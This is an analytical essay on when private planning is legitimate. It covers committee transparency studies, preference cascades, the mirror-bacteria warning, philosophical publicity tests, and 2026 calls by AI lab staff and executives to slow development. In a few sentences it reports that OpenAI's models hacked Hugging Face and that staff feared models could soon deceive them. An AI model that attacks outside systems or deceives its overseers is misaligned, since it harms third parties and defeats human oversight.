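*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2018) reports the opposite result from a laboratory experiment. Committee members received private information of varying accuracy, and openness made them worse at pooling it, both in discussion and in voting. Such an experiment can isolate conformity better than the Fed's records can, but its subjects don't have weeks to prepare between meetings, and the Fed's members improved in their preparation.

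Openness can also move the real discussion out of the meeting. Swank and his co-authors argue that experts hide disagreement because outsiders take it as a sign of incompetence, so if a meeting goes on the record, they will settle matters beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, wrote that the governors exchanged views frankly on the Monday before the committee met, without the regional presidents. This could explain why open disagreement among governors almost vanished, but it can't explain everything, because the results of Hansen and colleagues became stronger when they left out the governors other than Greenspan.

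Meeting in private removes the pressure to conform during discussion, but members still face pressure to impress outsiders afterwards. In the model in Swank and colleagues, this can lead a closed group to make worse decisions. Suppose a committee of three should take a bold step only if all three members favour it. Outsiders who see the bold step will infer that the experts agreed, and will think well of them. A committee that cares enough about its reputation will therefore sometimes take the step when only two members favour it, and then present a united front.

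The Bank of England has tried to get the benefits of both privacy and disclosure. Its rate-setters had come to debate freely on the first day of each meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day only, after an eight-year delay. Given the Fed evidence, this seems sensible. But the Fed studies compare how the same people behaved when they did and didn't expect the public to read their words later, so they can't show whether a larger or more varied group would have made better decisions.

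### What an audience does to reasons

In *Behind Closed Doors* (2004), the political theorist Simone Chambers distinguished two ways publicity can improve an argument. People who have to explain a view must make it consistent and find evidence for it. If they have to explain it to a varied public, they must also show why people unlike themselves should accept it.

Closed discussion can do well on the first count and badly on the second. If everyone in the room has similar interests, nobody has to justify a plan to those it would hurt, and members can mistake what suits the group for what is good for everyone. Chambers called this private reason. In open discussion, speakers who want to win over a crowd may flatter it or give it slogans. She called this plebiscitary reason, after the plebiscite, a mass vote on a simple question.

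For example, AI executives meeting in private might produce a careful schedule for slowing down without anyone asking whether the slowdown protects their market share. In a televised debate, someone would probably raise that question within minutes, but the participants might never get to the schedule. On Chambers's account, who belongs to a closed group matters as much as its privacy. A few members with opposed interests can force the group to give broader reasons, and so can knowing that it must later defend its plan in public.

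### Kantrowitz on the decay of secret projects

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz thought the harm from secrecy grows with time. His 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness* is about military technology, but its argument applies to any organisation that works in secret. He defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions".

Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which a powerful person has reasons of prestige, money or politics to defend. Scientists in an open field argue about cherished errors in journals and at conferences, where an outsider with better evidence can win. A critic inside a secret project can't call on outside experts, so the dispute turns into office politics and the senior person usually wins. Secrecy also hides waste and favouritism from anyone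 who might object. These problems matter most for ambitious projects, which tend to need several changes of direction.

He accepted that secrecy can work well for a short time. When an open society makes a project secret in an emergency, the scientists bring their habits of criticism with them, and the emergency discourages them from using secrecy to advance their careers. That would explain the success of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If the secrecy continues, new staff arrive who never learned those habits, and the organisation gradually gets worse at noticing its own mistakes, while everyone takes its early successes as proof that secrecy works.

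The essay gives few examples, and some facts count against its argument. The US National Security Agency probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. Private companies routinely develop products in secret without obvious decline, though competition may correct their mistakes, and government departments have no equivalent. Defence laboratories that had worked in secret since the 1950s were not clearly worse by the 1980s. There is better evidence that secrecy does steady harm than that the harm keeps growing. Steady harm might be acceptable indefinitely, while growing harm would be a reason to set an end date for the secrecy.

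If Kantrowitz was right, the frontier developers may still be in the period before secrecy weakens internal debate. Many of their senior researchers trained when AI companies published most of their work, so the quality of internal debate today may be a poor guide to its quality after another ten years of secrecy.

### Timelines, obsolete work and insularity

AI safety researchers have argued for years about private "timelines", forecasts of when AI will match or exceed human abilities. Someone might expect AI to reach that level soon because two existing techniques would work well together, and saying so could prompt a company to combine them. Critics of secrecy reply that forecasts shape which research people do, so a wrong forecast that no outsider has examined can waste years of work. Secrecy also leaves each newcomer to reconstruct the arguments or guess whom to trust, and gives other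 AI scientists a reason to dismiss the whole field.

One proposed compromise is to publish the forecast as probabilities, say how much of it rests on reasons too sensitive to share, and publish the rest of the reasoning. Publishing is also less risky when the forecaster might well be wrong, since a mistaken technical hunch does little to help anyone building AI.

Defenders of privacy answer that this can punish honest people. A researcher who correctly believes an idea is dangerous can't prove it without revealing the idea, and looks evasive for staying silent. The researcher could show the idea to someone both sides trust, who could confirm the danger. This would settle whether the researcher is sincere, but one trusted reader is still a weak check on whether the forecast is right.

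Secrecy at AI companies also makes it hard for independent researchers to know whether a developer has already solved the problem they are working on, or abandoned the type of model they are studying. Companies also use models they haven't released, and a safety method that works on last year's public system may fail on those. Some researchers have proposed that developers admit outsiders to a shared private research space under confidentiality agreements. Academics might refuse, since their careers depend on publishing, and each new member would make a leak more likely. But outside critics can be very useful once they are let in, as David Rein was at Anthropic.

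The broader complaint is that the field talks mostly to itself. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, by Celia Ford, argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, which freed them from academia's problems but may have lost them some of its strengths. Peer review is slow and often petty, but it makes authors answer someone who doesn't already agree with them. A later Transformer article, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, goes further, saying that AI safety work has traditionally "excluded the public by design".

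Several readers of Transformer thought Ford's criticism was out of date. One pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in research grants and could fund only half of the projects it wanted to, and that most researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety, publish at mainstream conferences. Another noted that people now do this work in a variety of places, including companies, government institutes, universities and start-ups. A third defended insularity as something the field must accept to move quickly. But a reader who runs an AI safety programme agreed with Ford that the field has a start-up mentality and spends too little time checking its assumptions.

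*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected, and thought outsiders might not realise how divided the AI safety field was. The sample is too small to show how common each view is, but it suggests that some insiders are critics whose arguments outsiders seldom hear. An official who consults one well-known expert may therefore mistake that person's view for a consensus.

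### The mirror bacteria warning

Biologists recently used private discussion to prepare a public warning about mirror bacteria. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks, while DNA uses "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium's molecules would have the opposite handedness. No one has made one, and in 2024 scientists thought it would take at least a decade, but some laboratories were interested in trying.

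Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. If it could find enough food in the wild, it might spread without limit.

A group of scientists examined this possibility in private for months before going public. The group eventually included 38 authors, among them immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists, biosecurity specialists and two Nobel laureates. Some members had a stake in the research they were judging. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave up the project because of the risks. She could change her mind before anyone had attacked her work in public.

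In December 2024, Adamala and colleagues published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. They did not oppose research on individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may make useful drugs. The report let specialists check each step of the argument, and the authors asked for wider debate while the technology was still far off.

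They held meetings at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and at the University of Manchester that September, and planned another in Singapore for 2026. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Critics included Ting Zhu, a Chinese chemist whose laboratory makes large mirror-image proteins. Zhu argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror life was still a distant prospect and that restrictions should not stop useful work on mirror molecules.

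The group had advantages that AI planners mostly lack. It had years to spare, no company was about to sell a mirror bacterium, and most biologists lost very little by abandoning the goal. Publication also revealed that the group had not settled how far a laboratory may go towards making a living mirror cell. Chemists who build the components have the most to lose from a strict limit, and after December 2024 they could argue about it in public.

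## Does private planning keep the safety effort small?

People can't join an effort they haven't heard of, so a group that plans in private limits its own size. In 2018, MIRI predicted that secrecy would make recruitment harder. A movement can also stay small when many people already agree with its aims but hide their beliefs.

The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, or publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social or professional pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many citizens disliked communist rule but acted as if they supported it, so each overestimated how much support the government had. Once some people protested without being crushed, others joined them, and governments that had looked secure fell within months.

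### Granovetter's thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that one person can make a large difference to what a group does. His example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to speaking out. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be speaking before that person joins in.

Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks first. The person with threshold 1 sees one speaker and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are speaking. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still speak, but everyone else would need to see at least two speakers, so nobody would join.

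In general, let *F*(*r*) be the number of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. If *r* people are speaking now, *F*(*r*) will be speaking at the next step, and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the first group, *F*(*r*) is one more than *r* until it reaches 100. In the second, *F*(1) = 1, so the process stops with one person speaking.

The two groups have almost the same opinions, with an average threshold of 49.5 in the first and 49.51 in the second. Yet an observer would probably describe the first as united and the second as one crank and 99 people who don't care.

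Confidentiality can stop objections from spreading even when the thresholds are favourable, because people respond only to the speakers they can see. An engineer who would object after seeing four others do so will stay silent if those four objected in a private meeting. The model is very simplified, though. It counts every speaker equally, but a chief executive's opinion probably affects more people than a new recruit's. It also assumes that private views don't change.

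### The case against tactical moderation

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety field of hiding its beliefs. Leahy and Alfour had talked to researchers, investors and politicians about halting progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Too many told them that stopping would be best but was politically impossible, and that asking for it would damage their credibility on smaller measures. These people said they would therefore be tactical in what they said while avoiding outright lies.

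Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a developer promises stricter safeguards as its models become more capable. Many safety researchers endorsed these policies much more loudly than they voiced their private belief that a saner world would stop development. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that promoted the idea, described its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour say that, as a result, people often told them they were a minority and that most of the field accepted further development. Companies used the same point against them.

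This is Granovetter's second group, in which the first speakers look isolated because those who agree with them are waiting to speak. Leahy and Alfour wanted the most influential people to go first. They imagined the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy announcing that there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying unless progress stopped. Safety staff at the companies would repeat this, followed by the company leaders who agreed. Leahy and Alfour accepted that anyone who spoke honestly would suffer for it in the short term.

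Their evidence is private conversations, and they don't say how many. People may also exaggerate their worries to please a worried visitor. Amodei has said he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates cite these practices because Anthropic hires for cultural fit, which would give its rivals a false impression of what recruits want.

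The most popular reply to Leahy and Alfour came from a reader who objected to the word "lying". The reader argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more achievable, provided they don't deny wanting $20. Similarly, someone could believe that a perfect society would pause AI but that scaling policies are the best thing to ask for in this one. Another reader complained that this quarrel about wording avoided the main point.

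The reply is right about the ethics of second-best proposals, but the comparison works partly because listeners know how wage campaigns operate. Most people assume a campaigner who asks for $15 would gladly take $20. An official who heard an expert praise scaling policies in 2023 had much less reason to guess that the expert would rather stop the whole enterprise. Advocates can avoid misleading anyone by stating both their first choice and the milder rule they are asking for, but an opponent can then describe the milder rule as the first step towards a ban.

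### Do blunt voices help moderate ones?

A second, practical defence of moderation is that mild proposals may win support that blunt ones would lose. Sociologists have studied, in other movements, the related question of whether a radical wing (a "radical flank") helps or harms the moderates.

Herbert Haines found in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984) that outside donations to moderate American civil rights groups grew as more militant groups became prominent in the 1960s. This suggests that white donors wanted to strengthen the leaders they found less threatening. Many other things changed in that decade, so the link might not be causal.

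Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the idea experimentally in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*. Participants read about animal rights or climate groups, and those who also read about a radical group became more supportive of the moderate one, because it looked less extreme. Radical tactics such as destroying property produced this effect, but a radical agenda alone did not. This limits how far the finding applies to AI, because those who want to halt AI development mostly pursue a radical aim through ordinary methods, such as books, letters and, for the campaign group ControlAI, briefings for legislators.

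The evidence also concerns support for moderate groups, and Leahy and Alfour complained that moderates were gaining at the expense of those who wanted to stop. The Alignment Research Center drew this contrast when it called its proposal a middle ground. A moderate group can benefit from a radical one while making the radical one's goal less likely.

Blunt critics can also influence companies directly. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that outspoken pressure has achieved a lot for the effort involved, partly because companies fear that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys" and leave. He advocates this kind of work, and its effects are hard to separate from those of everything else happening at the companies.

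### From private worry to public statements in 2026

The events of 2026 are a rough test of the threshold argument, because many insiders began to call for restraint within a few months of each other. The change started before Amodei's essay of September 12, which people often treat as its beginning.

The belief that AI might be extremely dangerous was already public. Time reported in 2023 that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who then led the three top developers, had signed the statement on extinction risk. According to the Center for AI Safety, 50,000 people, including leading AI scientists, signed a letter in 2025 calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. But few leaders at the companies supported slowing down. As late as January 2026, Amodei warned against "doomerism" and its calls for extreme action. Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* accused him of "striking down anyone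 who speaks too plainly".

Anthropic raised the idea of slowing or suspending development in early June, according to *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), an AFP report in ETV Bharat. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. About a week later, on July 28, employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter that commentators often link to September. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

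A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signatories. By mid-August there were 1,376, according to an opinion article in Deseret News (2026). *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the signatories as more than 1,300 computer scientists. All of them worked for an AI company, but they included recruiters, product managers and sales staff.

Several signatories gave reasons similar to Granovetter's argument. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and various companies can see that the others also want to slow down.

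Speaking still seemed risky to many of them. On the first day 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously, even though the letter was mild and had powerful backers. Amodei signed it, and according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Anonymous signatures are useful in a threshold model because they raise the visible count at little risk to the signer, but an employee can't tell from them whether anyone on their own team agrees.

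Most employees did not sign the open letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports one reader's estimates from that evening, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

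The Google figure is probably too high, since some signatories worked in other parts of Google. Anthropic's share might be larger because its staff worry more, or because signing is easier when the chief executive has signed. The 90% or more who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid, or not heard about the letter in time.

The response surprised observers who knew the field well. Daniel Kokotajlo became noticeably more optimistic about how society would handle AI, and Mowshowitz took the letter as strong evidence that support was greater than he had thought. If people with many contacts in the companies had underestimated how many employees would sign, the employees had probably underestimated it too.

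The public statements that followed were blunter. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'* (2026). Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", in a thread that drew tens of millions of views. Amodei published his essay on September 12. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with it the same day, while Hassabis said that the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

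### Hidden beliefs or new evidence?

In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz calls Coxon's resignation the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people reveal views they already held as they see others do so. Coxon's account supports this. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as writing that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon also said colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

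Altman's reply to Amodei also suggests that at least some of the conversation went on privately before the public heard about it, though for weeks rather than years. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Altman said pacing had been a "primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks.

Amodei says instead that he changed his mind. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He came to support slowing down in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. If his account is accurate, he wasn't hiding a wish to slow down when he criticised doomerism.

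Both explanations are probably true of different people. New evidence clearly mattered, but it can't account for everything, since Anthropic's June statement came before news of the hack. The organisers of the July letter had probably started before then too, because it is hard to agree a text with several companies and gather a thousand signatures in a week. But people had mostly concealed how strongly they felt and what they would support. The danger itself had been on the record for three years, which makes 2026 a less dramatic case than 1989.

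The letter's mild wording also hid differences. Nate Soares complained that it was "softpedaling" and should have mentioned the option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed with Soares about the danger but thought the organisers would have lost many signatures by using the word "stop". The signatories' comments suggest he was right. One signatory at OpenAI thought an indefinite international ban might become urgently necessary, while one at Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet. Another at OpenAI opposed stopping and called this the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable. The letter made it common knowledge that all of them wanted the option to slow down, but it didn't show how many wanted to use it.

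### What changed afterwards

Governments were unenthusiastic at first. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Trump had signed the White House accord with the companies by the end of September. Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access for outside evaluators, and Amodei reported in November that some evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

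Product releases continued. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on November 9. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what this would achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. His model suggests that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. The 14-day wait would do more, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI is taking over that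 research. These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that public agreement has so far slowed development very little.

It may have had more effect on who works on safety. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

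Some staff were still unwilling to give their names. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) reports that the Axios account of staff doubts in late November drew on at least 24 sources, some of whom thought their executives were out of touch with the danger. It had become easy to say that the industry should slow down, since every chief executive had said so, but criticising one's own employer was evidently still harder.

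### How small is the effort?

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on governance and other non-technical work, up from a total of about 400 in 2022. One signatory of the July letter put the worldwide number at "fewer than 10 000" without giving a source. That is compatible with McAleese's estimate, but the gap between them shows how much the count depends on the definition of safety work. A narrow count includes people trying to prevent catastrophes, while a broad one might add those who filter harmful content or secure ordinary AI products.

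Safety spending is harder to add up because much of the work happens inside companies. Open Philanthropy, an outside funder, expected to spend about $40 million through a single call for technical research in 2025. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, about 2,000 times as much, when it went public in November 2026.

Confidentiality probably explains only part of why the field is so small. The number of full-time workers nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, when company leaders publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction. But ChatGPT also appeared in those years and made AI far more prominent, so the leaders' candour can't account for all of the growth.

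Lack of funding is a strong rival explanation. The UK AI Security Institute had more good applications than it could pay for, so willing researchers were already waiting for money. Skills matter too, because newcomers need training from experienced people, and AI companies can pay those people very well for other work. Anthropic's transfers suggest that this shortage partly reflects priorities. The company already employed the engineers, and by moving well over 100 of them it may have added the equivalent of a tenth of McAleese's 2025 total.

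Hidden beliefs seem to affect how many people press for change more than how many do research. A researcher can apply for a grant without knowing what colleagues think about a slowdown. But an employee's decision whether to sign a letter, or a chief executive's decision whether to delay a model, depends much more on what others will do.

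## When is private planning by a few people legitimate?

A small group could make a good plan in private and still have no right to impose it on everyone else. People who call such a plan illegitimate may be making a moral judgement, that the planners had no authority to decide for others or could not justify the plan to them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the word in this moral sense, requiring reasons that the people bound by a decision can understand and could accept. Or they may mean that people do not in fact accept the decision. The two meanings need separate treatment because a government can win acceptance by lying, and a fair decision can be unpopular.

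### Kant's publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its "maxim", the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that a maxim can pass this test and still be unjust. The test applies to the principle rather than to each action, so details of an action may still be kept secret.

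Suppose an AI company lobbies for a licensing law, and its maxim is to frighten legislators into passing rules that only large companies can afford. Announcing this maxim would defeat its purpose, because legislators would refuse to pass the law. People could openly adopt a maxim of keeping an attack method private until engineers have fixed the flaw, since most of the public would still support it.

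Kant's own examples show how hard his publicity test is to use. He argued that a large state cannot announce a policy of annexing small neighbours, because they would unite against it. But a state so strong that nobody would intervene could announce the policy safely, and that would not make it just. The test can also wrongly reject a just plan. Police who announce the date of a mafia raid will find nobody there, yet the raid is not unjust. The philosopher David Luban suggested asking why publicity would defeat the plan. It counts against the plan if people would resist on morally justified grounds, but not if criminals would escape.

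Whether a maxim passes the test also depends on how generally it is worded. The police can't publish "raid the harbour on Tuesday", but they can publish "make surprise raids when a judge agrees". Almost any plan passes if it is worded generally enough, for example as "do whatever best protects humanity". Planners who want to apply the test honestly should therefore describe their plan specifically enough for the people it affects to recognise it.

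### Sidgwick's defence of secrecy

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held nearly the opposite view. As a utilitarian, he judged acts by how much happiness they produce. He argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that some acts are right only if they stay secret. For example, a teacher might do some good by quietly raising the mark of a student in despair, but marks would lose their value if everyone knew teachers did this. Sidgwick thought the doctrine itself should stay fairly secret, because most people would apply it badly. Bernard Williams later condemned this as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors.

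In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick. They argue that anyone who holds a consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their results, must accept that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. But as Brad Hooker notes in a reply, *Publicity in morality*, they agree that there are strong consequentialist reasons to be open about ethics in most circumstances.

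Defending secret morality can also make a person less credible. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the economist Bryan Caplan accuses Peter Singer of telling a "noble lie" by understating what utilitarianism demands so that people aren't put off giving to charity. Caplan may be wrong, but a listener who knows Singer's views on secrecy can't easily rule out the accusation. AI safety advocates who reason mainly from consequences have the same problem. An official who suspects that they say whatever would be most useful will discount their warnings, including the sincere ones.

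The philosopher Sissela Bok objected to Sidgwick's position, but she did not think secrecy was wrong in itself. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) lists three uses she recognised: letting a group consider a course of action before announcing it, preserving surprise where necessary, and protecting confidential information about private citizens. But in *Secrets* (1982) Bok argued that secrecy also damages the people who practise it. Without outside criticism, their judgement gets worse and they find it easier to excuse what they are doing, so Sidgwick's enlightened few may not stay enlightened. Bok also thought that secrecy becomes harder to justify as the secret-keepers gain more power over others. In *Lying* (1978), she asked would-be deceivers to imagine defending themselves before reasonable people, including those they meant to deceive.

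Research on closed committees only partly supports Bok's empirical claim about judgement. Her point about power is stronger, because even if the planners reasoned perfectly, being right about AI would not give them authority over other people.

### Thompson's test

The political scientist Dennis Thompson looked for a way to keep secrets without giving up democratic control. In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), he started from a dilemma. Citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they don't know about, but some policies that citizens want would fail if everyone knew the details. A town may want unmarked police cars, for instance, which are useless if the police publish their routes. Townspeople can still debate and vote on whether to have them. Thompson called this "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, describes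 what it requires of officials:

- They admit that they are keeping something secret.
- They give their reasons, in terms of general policies.
- They let the public know the process by which they adopt and pursue secret policies.

In an earlier book with Amy Gutmann, which Sagar quotes in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, Thompson also wanted citizens to be able to review the details after a policy takes effect.

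Thompson was writing about governments, and private groups start with a stronger claim to privacy. Mokrosinska accepts that clubs, churches and companies may have a right to privacy, because they need room to form their own aims without interference, but she denies it to governments and parliaments, which are accountable to citizens. A non-profit is therefore not obliged to publish its minutes just because someone wants to read them. But its claim to privacy seems weaker once it starts to plan what everyone else will have to do.

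Suppose the leaders of ten AI safety non-profits meet for a weekend to agree on a bill and on how to get it through Congress. They could meet Thompson's first requirement by saying on their websites that they coordinate their lobbying and do not publish the discussions. They would lose little by doing this. They could then explain that people speak more frankly in private and that opponents would exploit an early draft. Most listeners could accept these reasons, because the same reasons would justify privacy for the other side. A reason such as "voters would stop us if they understood the bill" would fail, because the voters' resistance would be justified.

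The process requirement is harder to meet. The public would need to know who belongs to the group, who funds it, and when outsiders can object. If the non-profits publish the bill and name their funders well before a vote, their weekend of private planning was an ordinary part of politics. But they fail this requirement if they hope to get the text into a larger law before anyone notices, even if the bill is excellent.

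Suppose a developer discovers that an unreleased model can do most of the work of its AI researchers, and tells nobody. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, calls a secret shallow if outsiders know that someone is withholding something, and deep if they don't know there is anything to ask about. Most secrets fall in between, depending on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Pozen argues that deep secrets are much harder to justify because outsiders can't challenge them. The developer's secret is deep as far as the public is concerned. A confidential report to a regulator would make it shallower, because people with different interests from the company's would then know.

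To pass the first step, the developer would have to announce that it has an important research capability it is not fully describing. It might withhold details to avoid helping attackers or prompting rivals to hurry. If its real reason is that regulators would step in, publicity would defeat the plan on legitimate grounds, and the plan would also fail Luban's version of Kant's test. The developer would also have to say who inside the company approves the secrecy, who outside can review it, and when it will end. These questions are more pressing if the capability could give the company power over everybody else. A developer that reveals a dangerous capability and withholds only the method, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their cryptography findings in December, has a much stronger case on the first two steps.

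Sagar raises the serious objection that the person who keeps a secret usually also decides how much can safely be said about it. Admitting that a secret exists can sometimes give it away, so officials can always claim that even their reasons for secrecy are too sensitive to share. US intelligence agencies long refused to publish even their total budget on these grounds. A developer could argue that merely mentioning a capability would reveal to rivals that it is possible.

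American freedom-of-information law suggests a partial remedy. An agency can give what lawyers call a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this can be compatible with publicity if people have openly debated the permitted grounds for such refusals and someone checks their use. A developer could publish in advance the kinds of capability it will neither confirm nor deny, and let an outside body with full access review each case. The company would then no longer decide alone what is safe to say, though the public would still have to trust the reviewers.

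Mokrosinska thinks Thompson asks for more than authority requires. On her account, citizens authorise the procedure a democratic government uses to make decisions, so a policy can bind them even if its content is secret. Accountability remains a problem, and she thinks the publicity Thompson asks for would only partly solve it. But this defence of secrecy is of little use to an AI company or a group of non-profits, because no electorate gave them a right to rule.

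People who plan in private may instead appeal to necessity, arguing that a catastrophe is near and there is no time to consult anyone. Mokrosinska examines this argument in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026). If a grave enough threat lets officials set aside a principle, each new threat gives them a reason to lower the threshold. When the British government vetoed the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war, it called the veto "exceptional", but the Information Commissioner observed that every important set of minutes might qualify as an exception. Mokrosinska concludes that necessity can't authorise secrecy in advance, although the community may later find no reason to regret it. Following the philosopher David Owen, she calls this vindication. People who hide a plan to prevent a disaster could therefore hope for forgiveness afterwards, but they couldn't claim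 a right to act as they did.

### Does openness make people accept decisions?

Jenny de Fine Licht, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, has run several experiments on whether the public accepts decisions. For *When does transparency generate legitimacy*, she, Naurin and colleagues had participants read short accounts of representatives making decisions in schools. The accounts differed in how open the process was, and the researchers measured how willing participants were to accept the decision. They concluded that the usual assumption of a simple positive link between openness and legitimacy is naive.

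According to de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), decision-makers could significantly raise acceptance of decisions made behind closed doors by carefully explaining their reasons afterwards. Letting people watch the debate, which the researchers call "fishbowl transparency", raised acceptance further only when the debate was respectful and rational.

*Transparent Communication in Counter Terrorism Policy* reports two survey experiments in Britain that found a similar difference between giving people information and giving them reasons. The experiments tested messages about Prevent, a government programme that aims to stop people being drawn into terrorism. When participants got more information about the policy, taken from real Prevent websites, they supported it less and became less willing to report suspected radicalisation, but their trust did not change. When the message gave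 the reasons for Prevent's controversial referral process, acceptance and trust rose, and fewer people intended to protest.

Secrecy can still reduce public support. In a randomised experiment reported in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, members of a representative German panel supported a policy less when they learned that negotiators had worked it out without transparency. The experiment was prompted by arguments over the European Union's trade talks with the United States and Canada. Its result fits with the Swedish results if people dislike closed negotiations but will forgive some of them for a good explanation.

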